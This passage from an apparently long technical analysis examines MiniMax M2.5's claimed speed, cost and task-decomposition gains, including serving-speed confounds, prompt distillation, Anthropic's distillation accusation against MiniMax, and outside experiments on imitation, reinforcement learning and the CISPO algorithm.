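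- **Task decomposition** can lower $O$, $C$ and $W$ if a better plan avoids unnecessary work. Parallel tool calling depends partly on decomposition, since the model has to recognise which steps are independent.

The token figure is a rough check on parallel tool calling, because each call the model avoids also means one less reading of the history. In the calendar example, merging three or four of the 65 calls into others would account for the 5.4 percent drop in tokens, even if the model opened the same files and produced the same output. At M2.1's average of 29 seconds per call, that would save less than two minutes.

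Parallel tool calling could still have saved more time than this. The merged calls might have included slow commands, such as full test runs. M2.5 might have merged many more calls but used extra tokens elsewhere, for example by opening files it didn't need. Or it might have used sub-agents, which can save time without saving tokens because each has its own history. MiniMax could show which of these happened by publishing the number of model calls and the number of tool calls in each. Without those counts, parallel tool calling remains a plausible cause of the speedup, but we can't tell how much time it saved.

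### Did both models run at the same speed?

MiniMax doesn't state either model's output speed in this comparison, only that it ran its software benchmarks on internal infrastructure. This is a serious gap because a faster server alone could explain much of the time saved.

MiniMax has sold both M2.1 and M2.5 in a standard version and a faster "lightning" version. Both versions of M2.1 were already on sale in January 2026, before M2.5 existed. The product page *MiniMax M2.1 Lightning* from Vercel, a cloud company that sells access to many models, lists about 100 tokens a second for the lightning version and about 60 for the original M2. Artificial Analysis measured M2.1 at 58.5 tokens a second on MiniMax's own service. M2.5 runs at 100 tokens a second in its lightning version and 50 in its standard one.

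MiniMax could therefore have compared the two models at the same speed, but it doesn't say in its post whether it did. It may have used different speeds, since it describes M2.5 as "served natively" at 100 tokens a second and attributes the time savings partly to inference speed.

The table shows how much this matters if each model generates 39,000 output tokens per bug, as M2.1 does in the calendar example.

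| Speed of M2.1 | Speed of M2.5 | Time saved by the server | Saving left for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 60 | 100 | 4.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 60 | 50 | −2.2 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

If MiniMax compared M2.1 at 60 tokens a second with M2.5 at 100, the faster server would account for about half the time saved. It would account for all of it if each bug took 76,500 output tokens, which the published figures don't rule out because that is only about 2 percent of the reported total. If MiniMax used the standard version of each model, M2.5 was at a speed disadvantage, and its way of working improved by more than the 8.5-minute saving suggests.

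The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 has the same problem. MiniMax says M2.5 matched the speed of Opus, which averaged 22.9 minutes. It also says 100 tokens a second is nearly twice the speed of other frontier models. If both statements apply to this test, M2.5 generated text nearly twice as fast as Opus but took as long, so it must have generated more text or spent more time waiting. Equal times therefore wouldn't mean the two models were equally efficient.

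Anyone with enough hardware could settle the question by running the public weights of both MiniMax models on the same machines, at the same speed and in the same scaffold.

### Why this comparison can't isolate the completion-time reward

Even at equal serving speeds, M2.1 and M2.5 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the completion-time reward did.

M2.5 and M2.1 also differ in general ability. An agent that understands a repository better makes fewer mistakes and finishes sooner, even if its training never rewarded speed. MiniMax reports that M2.5 scored 69.5 on AA-LCR, compared with 62.0 for M2.1. AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents, a skill that is useful to an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens. M2.5 didn't improve on every test, and scored lower than M2.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests difficult expert knowledge.

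The training data also changed. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the series' steepest gains to new kinds of tasks, including deep search, in the training data for M2.5 and M2.7. New search tasks could teach a model to choose better searches and so need fewer rounds. Training with context management may also have helped, and supervised fine-tuning could have taught M2.5 to imitate examples of parallel tool calls.

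The reward may not even have been new in M2.5. MiniMax's technical report presents it as part of the method for the whole series, without saying which release introduced it. If M2.1's training already included it, the comparison can't measure its effect at all.

A proper test would compare training with the reward to training with the reward's weight, $\beta$, set to zero. Because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, MiniMax would need to repeat each version several times. It would then test all the models on the same servers and report success rates alongside time, output tokens, model calls and tool calls per model call.

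If the models trained with the reward finished sooner than those trained without it and solved as many bugs, the reward would be the cause of the speedup. Fewer output tokens would suggest that it shortened the reasoning, and more tool calls per model call would suggest that it led the models to run more tools in parallel.

A third version, rewarded for using fewer tokens instead of less time, would help separate these effects. This reward would encourage shorter reasoning but give the model little reason to run slow commands in parallel. If it produced the same saving as the completion-time reward, measuring time would have added little. MiniMax later tested a length penalty while training M4, and the section on controlled experiments covers that test.

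The completion-time reward may well have helped, but better data, better general ability and faster servers could have produced the same published before-and-after figures without it.

### Is it cheap because it is efficient?

MiniMax also claims that running M2.5 continuously at 100 tokens a second costs $1 an hour, and that M2.5's total cost per bug is 10 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's.

The $1 figure is right if the model reads only slightly more tokens than it generates, as it might in a conversation. In an hour, the lightning version outputs 360,000 tokens, which cost $0.86 at the launch price of $2.40 per million. The remaining $0.14 pays for about 450,000 input tokens at $0.30 per million.

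An agent reads far more than it writes. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 processed 3.52 million tokens in 22.8 minutes, or about 9.3 million an hour. The cost depends mostly on caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the earlier history and charges less when the next call reuses it. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' models, listed MiniMax's cache prices for M2.5 as $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.375 per million written.

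For the calendar example with 63 calls, the lightning version would cost:

| | Per bug | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $1.14 | $2.99 |
| With all repeated input cached | $0.23 | $0.60 |

So for an agent, $1 an hour is too low without caching and too high when caching works perfectly.

MiniMax said the standard version costs $0.30 an hour at 50 tokens a second, half as much as the lightning version. According to LiteLLM's list, only output was half the price. Input cost $0.30 per million tokens in both versions, which matters because agents use mostly input. In MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, a price list from October 2026, the fast version's input costs $0.60 per million tokens, so the standard version is now half the price for both input and output.

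The comparison with Opus is harder to check, because MiniMax publishes neither the cost in dollars nor the number of tokens Opus used. But the claim can be broken into two parts. Roughly,

$$\text{cost ratio}=\text{price ratio}\times\text{token ratio}$$

MiniMax says that M2.5's output price is between a tenth and a twentieth of the prices of Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. If M2.5's tokens cost a tenth as much as Opus's on average, then a tenth of the cost per bug means that both models used about the same number of tokens. If they cost a twentieth as much, M2.5 used about twice as many. The exact ratio depends on input and cache prices, but the lower price per token could explain the whole difference in cost per bug, so that difference doesn't show that M2.5 needs fewer tokens than Opus.

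Prices also change for reasons unrelated to how a model works. MiniMax's October price list shows a permanent 50 percent discount on M3, which halves the cost of a task without changing the number of steps. M2.7 has the same input and output prices as M2.5, but reading from its cache costs $0.06 per million tokens instead of $0.03. In the calendar example, the same 63 calls on the standard version would cost about $0.28 with M2.7 and $0.18 with M2.5.

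Comparing M2.5 with M2.1 avoids this problem, since MiniMax sold both at the same prices. If the shares of input, output and cached tokens stayed about the same, the cost of a bug fix fell by only about 5 percent, in line with the drop in tokens used, so the main benefit to users was faster fixes.

### What MiniMax measured afterwards

*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax's technical report from May, doesn't repeat these measurements. Its evaluation compares M2.7 with M2.5 on 23 benchmarks, but only by score. It gives scores for BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE but not the number of search rounds, and it leaves out SWE-bench Verified. It also doesn't measure how often either model works in parallel or how long either takes.

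When MiniMax announced M4 in December, it published a different kind of speed comparison. It reported that M4, producing 100 tokens a second on Huawei's 950DT chips, had three times the throughput of the rival model Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. That result reflects the model's architecture and the hardware, and doesn't depend on how many calls M4 needs to fix a bug.

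## Task decomposition, learned from reward or from imitation

MiniMax published times and token counts to support its claim that M2.5 works efficiently, but no comparable figures for its claim that M2.5 breaks tasks down well. The most specific evidence for the second claim is M2.5's tendency to write a specification before any code, which MiniMax says "emerged during training" and calls a significant improvement over earlier models.

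In its technical report three months later, MiniMax described experts who instructed the model to write specifications first, and a training method after which the model no longer needed the instruction. The habit therefore seems to have been taught deliberately, although the word "emerged" suggests otherwise.

### Four ways to break a task down

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a web application for booking clinic appointments. The agent could divide the work in at least four ways.

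| Form | In the clinic example | What MiniMax published about M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The agent describes the booking form, database and calendar before writing any code | A statement that M2.5 does this, without saying how often |
| To-do list | It lists twelve steps and marks each one when it is done | No measurement |
| Parallel tool calls | It opens three files at once | A statement that they helped M2.5 finish sooner, without counts |
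| Delegation | A sub-agent writes the reminder emails while the main agent builds the form | No measurement |

MiniMax paid more attention to delegation in its next release, M2.7, when MiniMax advertised a capability called Agent Teams.

The completion-time reward also affects the four forms differently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says the reward encourages the model to "discover and exploit parallelism opportunities". It also lists the overhead of calling sub-agents as a cause of slow rollouts, so the reward should favour delegation only when a sub-agent saves more time than calling it adds.

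Writing a plan also takes time. At 100 tokens a second, a 1,500-token specification takes 15 seconds. This reduces the reward by 0.00125 under the invented settings from the section on rewards, a reference time of 20 minutes and a weight of 0.2 on speed. The plan would make up for that by saving 15 seconds later or by raising the chance of success by about an eighth of a percentage point, so a reward for speed shouldn't eliminate useful planning.

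### Teaching a habit and then removing the instruction

The technical report describes specification-writing in tasks where the model builds a whole application. MiniMax's experts wrote system prompts (standing instructions that the model sees before the user's request) to correct known weaknesses in the company's early models, such as overusing template-like gradient backgrounds on web pages. The prompts also included instructions to write a specification before implementing anything, keep a structured to-do list for complex tasks and test its own work.

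A model that does these things only when a prompt asks for them still depends on the prompt. To make them the default, MiniMax used a method called prompt distillation. For the clinic application, with some invented details, it would work like this:

1. The experts write a system prompt with 40 instructions, one of which is to write a specification first. The model receives the full prompt and the request for a booking application.
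2. The model makes several attempts. Because of the instruction, nearly all of them start with a specification.
3. A verifier agent tests the finished applications, and MiniMax keeps the attempts that score well.
4. MiniMax deletes some instructions from the prompt, including the one about specifications, but leaves the attempts unchanged.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce each attempt after seeing only the shortened prompt. The model learns to start with a specification even though nothing in its context asks for one.

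In symbols, the method samples an attempt $y$ for a request $x$ under one prompt and trains on it under another:

$$y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}(\cdot\mid p_{\text{full}},x),\qquad \text{then raise}\quad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid p_{\text{short}},x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ is the model that makes the attempts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{short}}$ are the two prompts. Suppose the model starts by writing a specification 95 percent of the time when the prompt asks for one and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. Training on enough of these pairs raises the 5 percent towards 95.

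MiniMax says it removes only parts of the prompt, but doesn't say which parts or how often. Leaving some instructions in place may help the model keep its ability to follow detailed prompts, because each example still depends partly on such a prompt. Shorter prompts also save tokens. Instructions of 2,000 tokens, sent with each of 63 model calls, would add 126,000 tokens to a task, or about 3.6 percent of the tokens M2.5 uses on an average software bug.

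Nearly every attempt contains a specification, so the filter in step 3 can't show whether specifications help. The verifier only compares applications built from specifications with each other. If the experts had asked for a useless but harmless habit, it would have passed the filter just as easily. At this stage, the reason to write specifications is the experts' judgement that they help.

### Was this how M2.5 learned it?

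MiniMax doesn't say in the technical report when in the M2 series it began using prompt distillation. The prompts closely match the behaviour MiniMax described in February, since both involve planning before coding and careful interface design. The prompts were also meant to correct weaknesses in early models, which fits M2.5, the third release in the series.

But some of the data described in the same part of the technical report came too late for M2.5, and the prompts may have too. The report suggests that the prompts came first, but M2.5 may have developed the habit without one, and MiniMax's experts may then have liked the results and written the habit into their instructions for M2.7.

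If MiniMax used these prompts for M2.5, imitation is the simplest explanation for the habit. Supervised fine-tuning would have trained the model on this behaviour, and no published part of the reward mentions specifications.

Reinforcement learning could still have produced the habit without rewarding it specifically. An agent that starts coding immediately might forget several of the clinic's requirements, or have to rebuild a database that can't handle repeat appointments. If writing a specification first prevents these mistakes, attempts that include one will score higher on average, and the updates will make specifications more likely. The process reward could also contribute if a good plan counts as well-structured reasoning. This reading fits MiniMax's statement that its reinforcement learning setup encourages good task breakdown.

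The two methods may have worked together, with imitation introducing the habit and reward strengthening it. Reinforcement learning is a slow way to find behaviour the model rarely tries. If the model writes a specification in 1 percent of attempts, and training compares eight attempts at each task, only about 8 percent of the groups include a specification. If fine-tuning first raises the rate to 75 percent, about 90 percent of the groups include attempts both with and without one.

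Suppose one of those groups has six attempts with a specification and two without. Three of the six succeed, and both of the others fail. The average reward is 0.375, so each success gets a weight of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. The weights for the six attempts with a specification add up to 3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = +0.75, and those for the other two add up to −0.75, so the update favours specifications. If specifications wasted time or led to worse applications, the same calculation would tend to discourage them.

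Imitation can also make a habit so common that reinforcement learning offers few comparisons between attempts with and without it. If the model writes a specification in 99.5 percent of attempts, only about 4 percent of the groups of eight will contain an attempt without one. The model would then have few chances to learn when a specification is unnecessary, such as for a simple one-page website.

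MiniMax did not publish how often the model wrote specifications just after supervised fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning. Comparing the two rates would largely show whether the model learned to do this from reward or from imitation. A rise from 10 to 80 percent would suggest it learned mostly from reward, while a rise from 80 to 85 percent would suggest it learned mostly from imitation.

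### Keeping earlier reasoning in view

MiniMax does say how training introduced another form of planning, interleaved thinking. The model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and all its earlier reasoning stays in the context. According to the technical report, supervised fine-tuning was meant to "instill the desired interleaved thinking behavior".

MiniMax contrasts this with two alternatives. A model could do all its reasoning before its first tool call, but then it couldn't adjust its plan in response to the results. Or it could reason before every call while the scaffold deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so that it has to work out its conclusions again. With interleaved thinking, the history grows like this:

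$$H_{t+1}=H_t\oplus[r_t,a_t]\oplus[o_t]$$

$H_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's reasoning, $a_t$ is its tool call, $o_t$ is the result, and $\oplus$ means adding text to the end. If the scaffold deletes old reasoning, the next history contains $a_t$ and $o_t$ but not $r_t$.

Suppose an agent is fixing the calendar library's leap-year bug. It reads the code that interprets dates and concludes that this code handles 29 February correctly, so the error must be in the function that counts days. If this reasoning stays in the context, the agent can start its next turn from that conclusion. If the scaffold deletes the reasoning, the agent can still see the code but not what it concluded, so it may examine the same code again. A plan that exists only in the model's reasoning would also be lost, but a specification saved as a file would survive.

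MiniMax describes each turn as a loop of planning, acting and reflecting. The model reviews the information it has and chooses a next step, makes a tool call, then compares the result with the expected one. The loop lets the model break up a task as it works, which is useful when the steps can't all be known in advance.

In the ablation mentioned in the section on Forge, the model did worse without its earlier reasoning, which suggests that keeping that reasoning is valuable. But the technical report gives no scores for that test and doesn't say which model MiniMax used. Raschka finds the result intuitive, because a long trajectory contains partial conclusions and rejected hypotheses that may take a lot of computation to reconstruct after every tool call.

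The size of the gain matters because keeping the reasoning uses many tokens. In the earlier calendar example with 63 calls, suppose 400 of the 600 tokens that the model outputs on each call are reasoning. Reading that reasoning again on every later call adds

$$\frac{63\times 62}{2}\times 400=781{,}200$$

tokens, or about 22 percent of the total. This could still be efficient if it prevents enough repeated work, but MiniMax's published result doesn't allow that comparison. The ablation also changes only what the model sees while it works, so it can't show whether imitation or reward taught the model to plan.

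### Scores on long building tasks

If M2.5 plans well, the benefit should be greatest on large projects. MiniMax reports scores on three internal benchmarks made up of such projects. In NL2Repo, the model writes a whole code repository from a written description, and in VIBE-Pro it builds a complete application. HyperTask consists of long projects with about 100 requirements each. The table shows the scores from the technical report, which doesn't give results for GPT-5.4 on two of the benchmarks.

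| Model | NL2Repo | HyperTask | VIBE-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 54.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.8 | 67.6 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | 75.7 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.3 | 74.1 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.9 | 50.9 | 41.0 |

M2.5 is 1.4 points behind Opus 4.6 on VIBE-Pro, but 16.3 points behind on HyperTask and 17.1 on NL2Repo, where it has the lowest score in the table. These results don't suggest that M2.5 is unusually good at organising large projects, although a model can plan well and still score badly because of coding mistakes.

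A score measures the finished product, which depends on much more than planning. The benchmark would give the same score to an agent that wrote a careful specification for the clinic application and one that started immediately and fixed problems as they appeared, if both met the same 17 of 20 requirements.

The rankings also differ between benchmarks. M2.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8.5 points on HyperTask and 13.2 on VIBE-Pro but loses to it by 9.3 on NL2Repo. Planning ability alone should put the same model ahead on all three, so familiarity with the type of task probably matters too. M2.7 improved on M2.5 by 13.2 points on NL2Repo but only 1.4 on VIBE-Pro, and MiniMax attributes the NL2Repo gain to new training data.

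The scaffold can also do some of the planning. On NL2Repo, MiniMax ran every model except GPT-5.4 in Claude Code and replaced the default system prompt with one of its own. MiniMax doesn't publish that prompt, but if it told the models to plan first, the test would partly measure how well they follow instructions.

A more direct test would give M2.5 the same projects twice, once as usual and once with an instruction not to write a plan. The drop in score would show how much the plans helped, although the instruction might also disrupt the model's work in other ways. Researchers could also count how often M2.5 writes a specification and how many of the specified features appear in the finished application.

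### The unnamed teachers

Imitation may have taught M2.5 much more than a habit of writing specifications. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that MiniMax distilled trajectories for search, office, finance and slide tasks from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation today is better described as training on synthetic data, because developers usually collect text from a stronger model and train their own to predict it.

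These trajectories can teach a way of working as well as correct answers. If a teacher divides a research question into five searches and runs three of them together, the student learns to produce the same sequence. MiniMax was open about wanting to copy some of its teachers' qualities, and for slides it preferred teachers whose work had the visual quality it wanted from its own model.

MiniMax doesn't name the teachers, which could be its own specialised models, other companies' open-weight models or commercial models such as Claude. The technical report doesn't mention outside teachers in its account of coding data. For application building, it says only that "the model" received the experts' prompt, so MiniMax's own model could have produced the examples. M2.5 might therefore have learned its specification habit from predecessors that were following instructions, even if it learned its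 search habits from a stronger model.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after MiniMax released M2.5, Anthropic accused it and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of secretly distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax targeted agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. If orchestration means coordinating several tools or agents, it is closely related to task decomposition.

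Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and says the companies reached it through services that resell access. It attributed the largest campaign to MiniMax using request metadata and evidence about the infrastructure behind the accounts, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but it published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It had an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with MiniMax and used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, but it is also the company best placed to see unusual traffic to its own models.

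Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and followed it through to the launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't name the MiniMax model or give the campaign's dates. M2.5 fits the description and was MiniMax's most recent release when Anthropic made the accusation, but M2.1 and M2 had also launched by then.

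MiniMax's technical report, which appeared three months later, doesn't address the accusation. American officials later accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July, and China's Ministry of Commerce responded. The ministry didn't address the evidence about MiniMax, but it rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

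Distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when companies use it on their own models. It objects to competitors extracting Claude's capabilities through fraudulent accounts. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. That debate has little bearing on what M2.5 learned, because a model learns the same behaviour from an example however the company obtained it.

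### How much came from reinforcement learning?

MiniMax credits "massive-scale RL" for M2.5's capabilities in its post on the Forge training system, and mlabonne describes the model as "trained primarily" by that method. Neither quantifies how much reinforcement learning contributed. MiniMax later disclosed how much computing it used for M4's reinforcement learning relative to pre-training, but hasn't published that ratio for M2.5.

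If Anthropic's accusation is correct and concerns M2.5, MiniMax had access to 13 million exchanges with a stronger model. If an exchange is one request and one reply, and a typical trajectory has 50 model calls, those exchanges would make 260,000 complete trajectories, enough to teach M2.5 a great deal about planning and tool use before reinforcement learning began.

But the number of exchanges doesn't show how MiniMax used them. Anthropic says companies collect outputs either to train on them directly or to create tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. It also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude supplied the reward. MiniMax could have used some of its exchanges for reinforcement learning in similar ways and discarded others. So even a complete record of the exchanges wouldn't separate the effect of imitation from that of reward.

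Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation matters most for imitation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that it is a key step in supervised fine-tuning and in the training just before it, where it gives a model its initial reasoning habits. He doubts that Claude's outputs had a substantial effect through reinforcement learning at DeepSeek and other companies, because there were very few samples. That argument is stronger for DeepSeek than for MiniMax, whose alleged total was nearly 90 times as large.

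M2.5's own model calls probably outnumbered the alleged exchanges. At the rate of 4 million calls a day assumed earlier, two months of reinforcement learning would have used about 240 million, roughly 18 times the number of exchanges. But M2.5 may have learned much less from each call, because a rollout of 50 calls may provide little more than one score at the end, whereas an example to imitate provides a target for every token.

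MiniMax also had a practical reason to rely on imitation, because learning from good examples can take much less computing than discovering the same behaviour through trial and error. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined.

However, a model can reach roughly M2.5's level in coding without distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft (2026) says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without any, and reports a score of 52.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software repairs. MiniMax reports 55.4 percent for M2.5. Microsoft's model uses 35 billion parameters for each token, more than three times as many as M2.5, and the companies may have used different scaffolds. These results don't show whether MiniMax used distillation.

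MiniMax produced more direct evidence while choosing an attention mechanism for M2, when it tested a model of the same size and general design after supervised fine-tuning. With the mechanism that MiniMax eventually chose, the model fixed 54.7 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. M2.5 later fixed 80.2 percent. So imitation was enough for a model of this kind to fix more than half of the bugs, apparently before any reinforcement learning.

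The remaining 25.5 points can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. MiniMax also improved its example data between that experiment and M2.5, and may have used a different scaffold for the test. A score for M2.5 itself, taken after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, would give a much better estimate, but MiniMax hasn't published one.

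## Controlled experiments on the same training methods

MiniMax hasn't published a score for M2.5 from before reinforcement learning, but *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University, Dartmouth College and Microsoft, reports one for a smaller model. The researchers trained this model to imitate M2.5, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, and tested it after each stage. Other experiments vary the algorithm or the penalty for long outputs. All of these experiments trained models other than M2.5, so how well their results apply to M2.5 depends on how closely their models, tasks and training resemble MiniMax's.

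### Imitation first, then reward

Yu and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The tasks were everyday jobs such as reading email, searching a knowledge base or updating a helpdesk ticket. For the imitation stage, M2.5 attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the 892 successful trajectories. They then ran reinforcement learning on 343 tasks with GRPO, comparing eight rollouts of each task.

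The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks. ClawEval appears twice because the researchers counted both the tasks a model solved in all three attempts and those it solved in at least one.

| Model | ClawEval, all three attempts | ClawEval, at least one | QwenClawBench | MCPAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.3 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 12.4 |
| After imitation | 21.7 | 52.1 | 32.1 | 23.6 |
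| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 55.9 | 33.7 | 28.1 |
| M2.5, the teacher | 47.2 | 65.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 |

Imitation did the most to widen the range of tasks the model could solve, adding 12.3 points compared with 3.8 from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did more to improve reliability. Among the ClawEval tasks the model solved at least once, the share it solved every time was 42 percent after imitation and 57 percent after reinforcement learning.

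The other gains from reinforcement learning are small. The MCPAtlas score rose from 23.6 to 28.1 percent, but this test had only 89 tasks, so the gain is from 21 tasks to 25 and could easily be chance.

The researchers also compared the model's behavior before and after reinforcement learning. It got better at checking its own work, using the tools a task called for and completing plans with several steps, but it remained weak at recovering from errors. This suggests that rewarding success can improve how an agent carries out a plan, which is relevant to MiniMax's claim about task decomposition, although completing a plan isn't the same as dividing a job up well. Part of the improvement may also come from extra training of any kind, because the experiment didn't test a version of the model that received more imitation training instead of reinforcement learning.

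The proportions probably don't transfer to M2.5. It has about three times as many active parameters, and MiniMax's reinforcement learning used far more than 343 tasks, so reward may have contributed much more. Still, it is a reasonable guess that M2.5 also learned many of its abilities through imitation and learned to use them reliably through reward.

### Training through other people's scaffolds

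OpenForge RL works much like the black-box part of Forge. A proxy does the gateway's job, and each scaffold runs in its own remote container. Yu and colleagues paired each task with either a simple loop called ReAct or one of three more elaborate scaffolds, ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. They used eight GPUs for training.

Outside researchers got the same basic design to work at a small scale, which makes MiniMax's account of black-box training credible. They used GRPO, so the design doesn't depend on CISPO.

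In controlled experiments, training carried over to similar scaffolds. Some scaffolds were much harder to learn than others, and simpler ones were easier. This supports MiniMax's claim that M2.5 works well in unfamiliar scaffolds, but only for scaffolds similar to those used in training. M2.5 may have scored well in Droid, for instance, only because Droid resembles scaffolds from its training.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the training. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families in eight scaffolds and found that a structured scaffold raised scores by up to 15.7 points over a bare ReAct loop. The largest gain from reinforcement learning in the table above is 10 points. Anyone comparing two models has to use the same scaffold for both, or the effect of a better scaffold could be mistaken for the effect of better training.

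### Does the number of environments matter?

MiniMax reported more than 200,000 programming environments for M2.5, nearly 600 times as many as the 343 tasks that produced the 10-point gain. Since so few tasks can produce a gain, an improvement after reinforcement learning isn't evidence that the number of environments caused it. The comparison doesn't show that MiniMax didn't need the additional environments, because the smaller model started from a low score, and Yu and colleagues based their training tasks on typical uses of the same kind of agent that their benchmarks test.

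Building a large number of environments can also cost less than one might expect. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each, which would put 200,000 at about $15,000. Their environments use mock services, such as an imitation email account, while MiniMax had to get real repositories to build and run, so its costs were surely higher. Li and colleagues found their generated tasks at least as coherent and clear as tasks written by people. Those qualities make the tasks usable as tests, but are weak evidence of how much a model would learn from them.

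On whether gains flatten, the most careful measurements concern computing rather than environments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured how the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems rose with computing. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

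$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ the pass rate after an amount of computing $C$. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, a run gets 50 percent of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80 percent at twice that amount, 94 percent at four times and 98 percent at eight times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

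So gains flatten when a model keeps practising on the same problems. But the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and new environments might raise the limit on those gains. MiniMax reports that M4's gains from reinforcement learning had not levelled off at a fifth of its pre-training compute, and it plans to raise the share to 50 percent. MiniMax kept adding tasks for M4, so both the extra compute and the new tasks could have contributed to the continued gains.

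Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of environments by training copies of one model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, with the same total number of rollouts, and testing them on repositories that none of them had seen. They could measure the effect of variety by comparing 100,000 tasks made from 20,000 pull requests with 100,000 tasks that each come from an unrelated pull request. This second comparison would be even more useful for M2.5, because MiniMax makes several variants from each pull request. Repeating the training after removing tasks with faulty tests would show how much task quality matters. None of the experiments above makes these comparisons, so they don't show how the number, variety and quality of tasks rank in importance.

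### CISPO on mathematics

CISPO has been tested more directly. MiniMax ran the first comparison for *MiniMax-M1* in June 2025. It took Qwen2.5-32B, with no prior supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on mathematics problems separately with CISPO, GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model trained with CISPO scored higher than the other two after the same number of training steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

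This result is useful but narrow. MiniMax tested its own algorithm on a competition with only 30 problems. Its setup for M1 also reused each batch for 16 rounds of updates, which gives PPO-style clipping more chances to discard the same rare tokens. The algorithm's advantage could shrink with fewer rounds.

Khatri and colleagues at Meta independently tested CISPO on a model with 8 billion parameters, comparing it with DAPO and with GSPO, which calculates one probability ratio for a whole output instead of one per token. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. The researchers chose CISPO for their final recipe, ScaleRL.

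The gap was much smaller within the full recipe. DAPO's formula reached a similar ceiling there but less efficiently, with a steepness $B$ of 1.77 instead of 2.01. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ were the same for both, DAPO would need about 16 percent more compute to get 90 percent of the gain. Avoiding that extra compute is worthwhile, but the saving is far smaller than the factor of two in MiniMax's test.

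While working on M1, MiniMax noticed that the software generating rollouts and the software training the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. If the first gives a token 1.0 percent and the second gives it 1.2 percent, the importance ratio is 1.2 before training has changed the model. MiniMax reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers. In Khatri and colleagues' experiment, this change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

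The same study tested three choices that the published accounts of M2.5 leave partly open:

- **Replacing the model mid-rollout.** Sending new parameters to the generating machines while they were still writing gave a similar ceiling to waiting for a full batch, but training reached it with much less computing, because machines sat idle less often. If Forge does this, it is probably a sensible choice.
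- **Averaging.** The best results came from giving each problem equal weight. MiniMax's formula for the M2 series appears to do the same, since it averages over the tokens from one task's rollouts and then over tasks.
- **Dividing by the standard deviation.** This made little difference to performance. But these were pass-or-fail problems, so the result says nothing about the main risk for M2.5, which is that the division could magnify tiny differences in completion time.

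### CISPO on agent tasks

M2.5 was trained mostly on agent tasks, whereas mathematics problems have one answer and involve no tools. *ARLArena* reports the independent test on agent tasks, in which CISPO scored 34.03 on average, below GRPO's 46.16. GSPO did best of the existing clipping methods.

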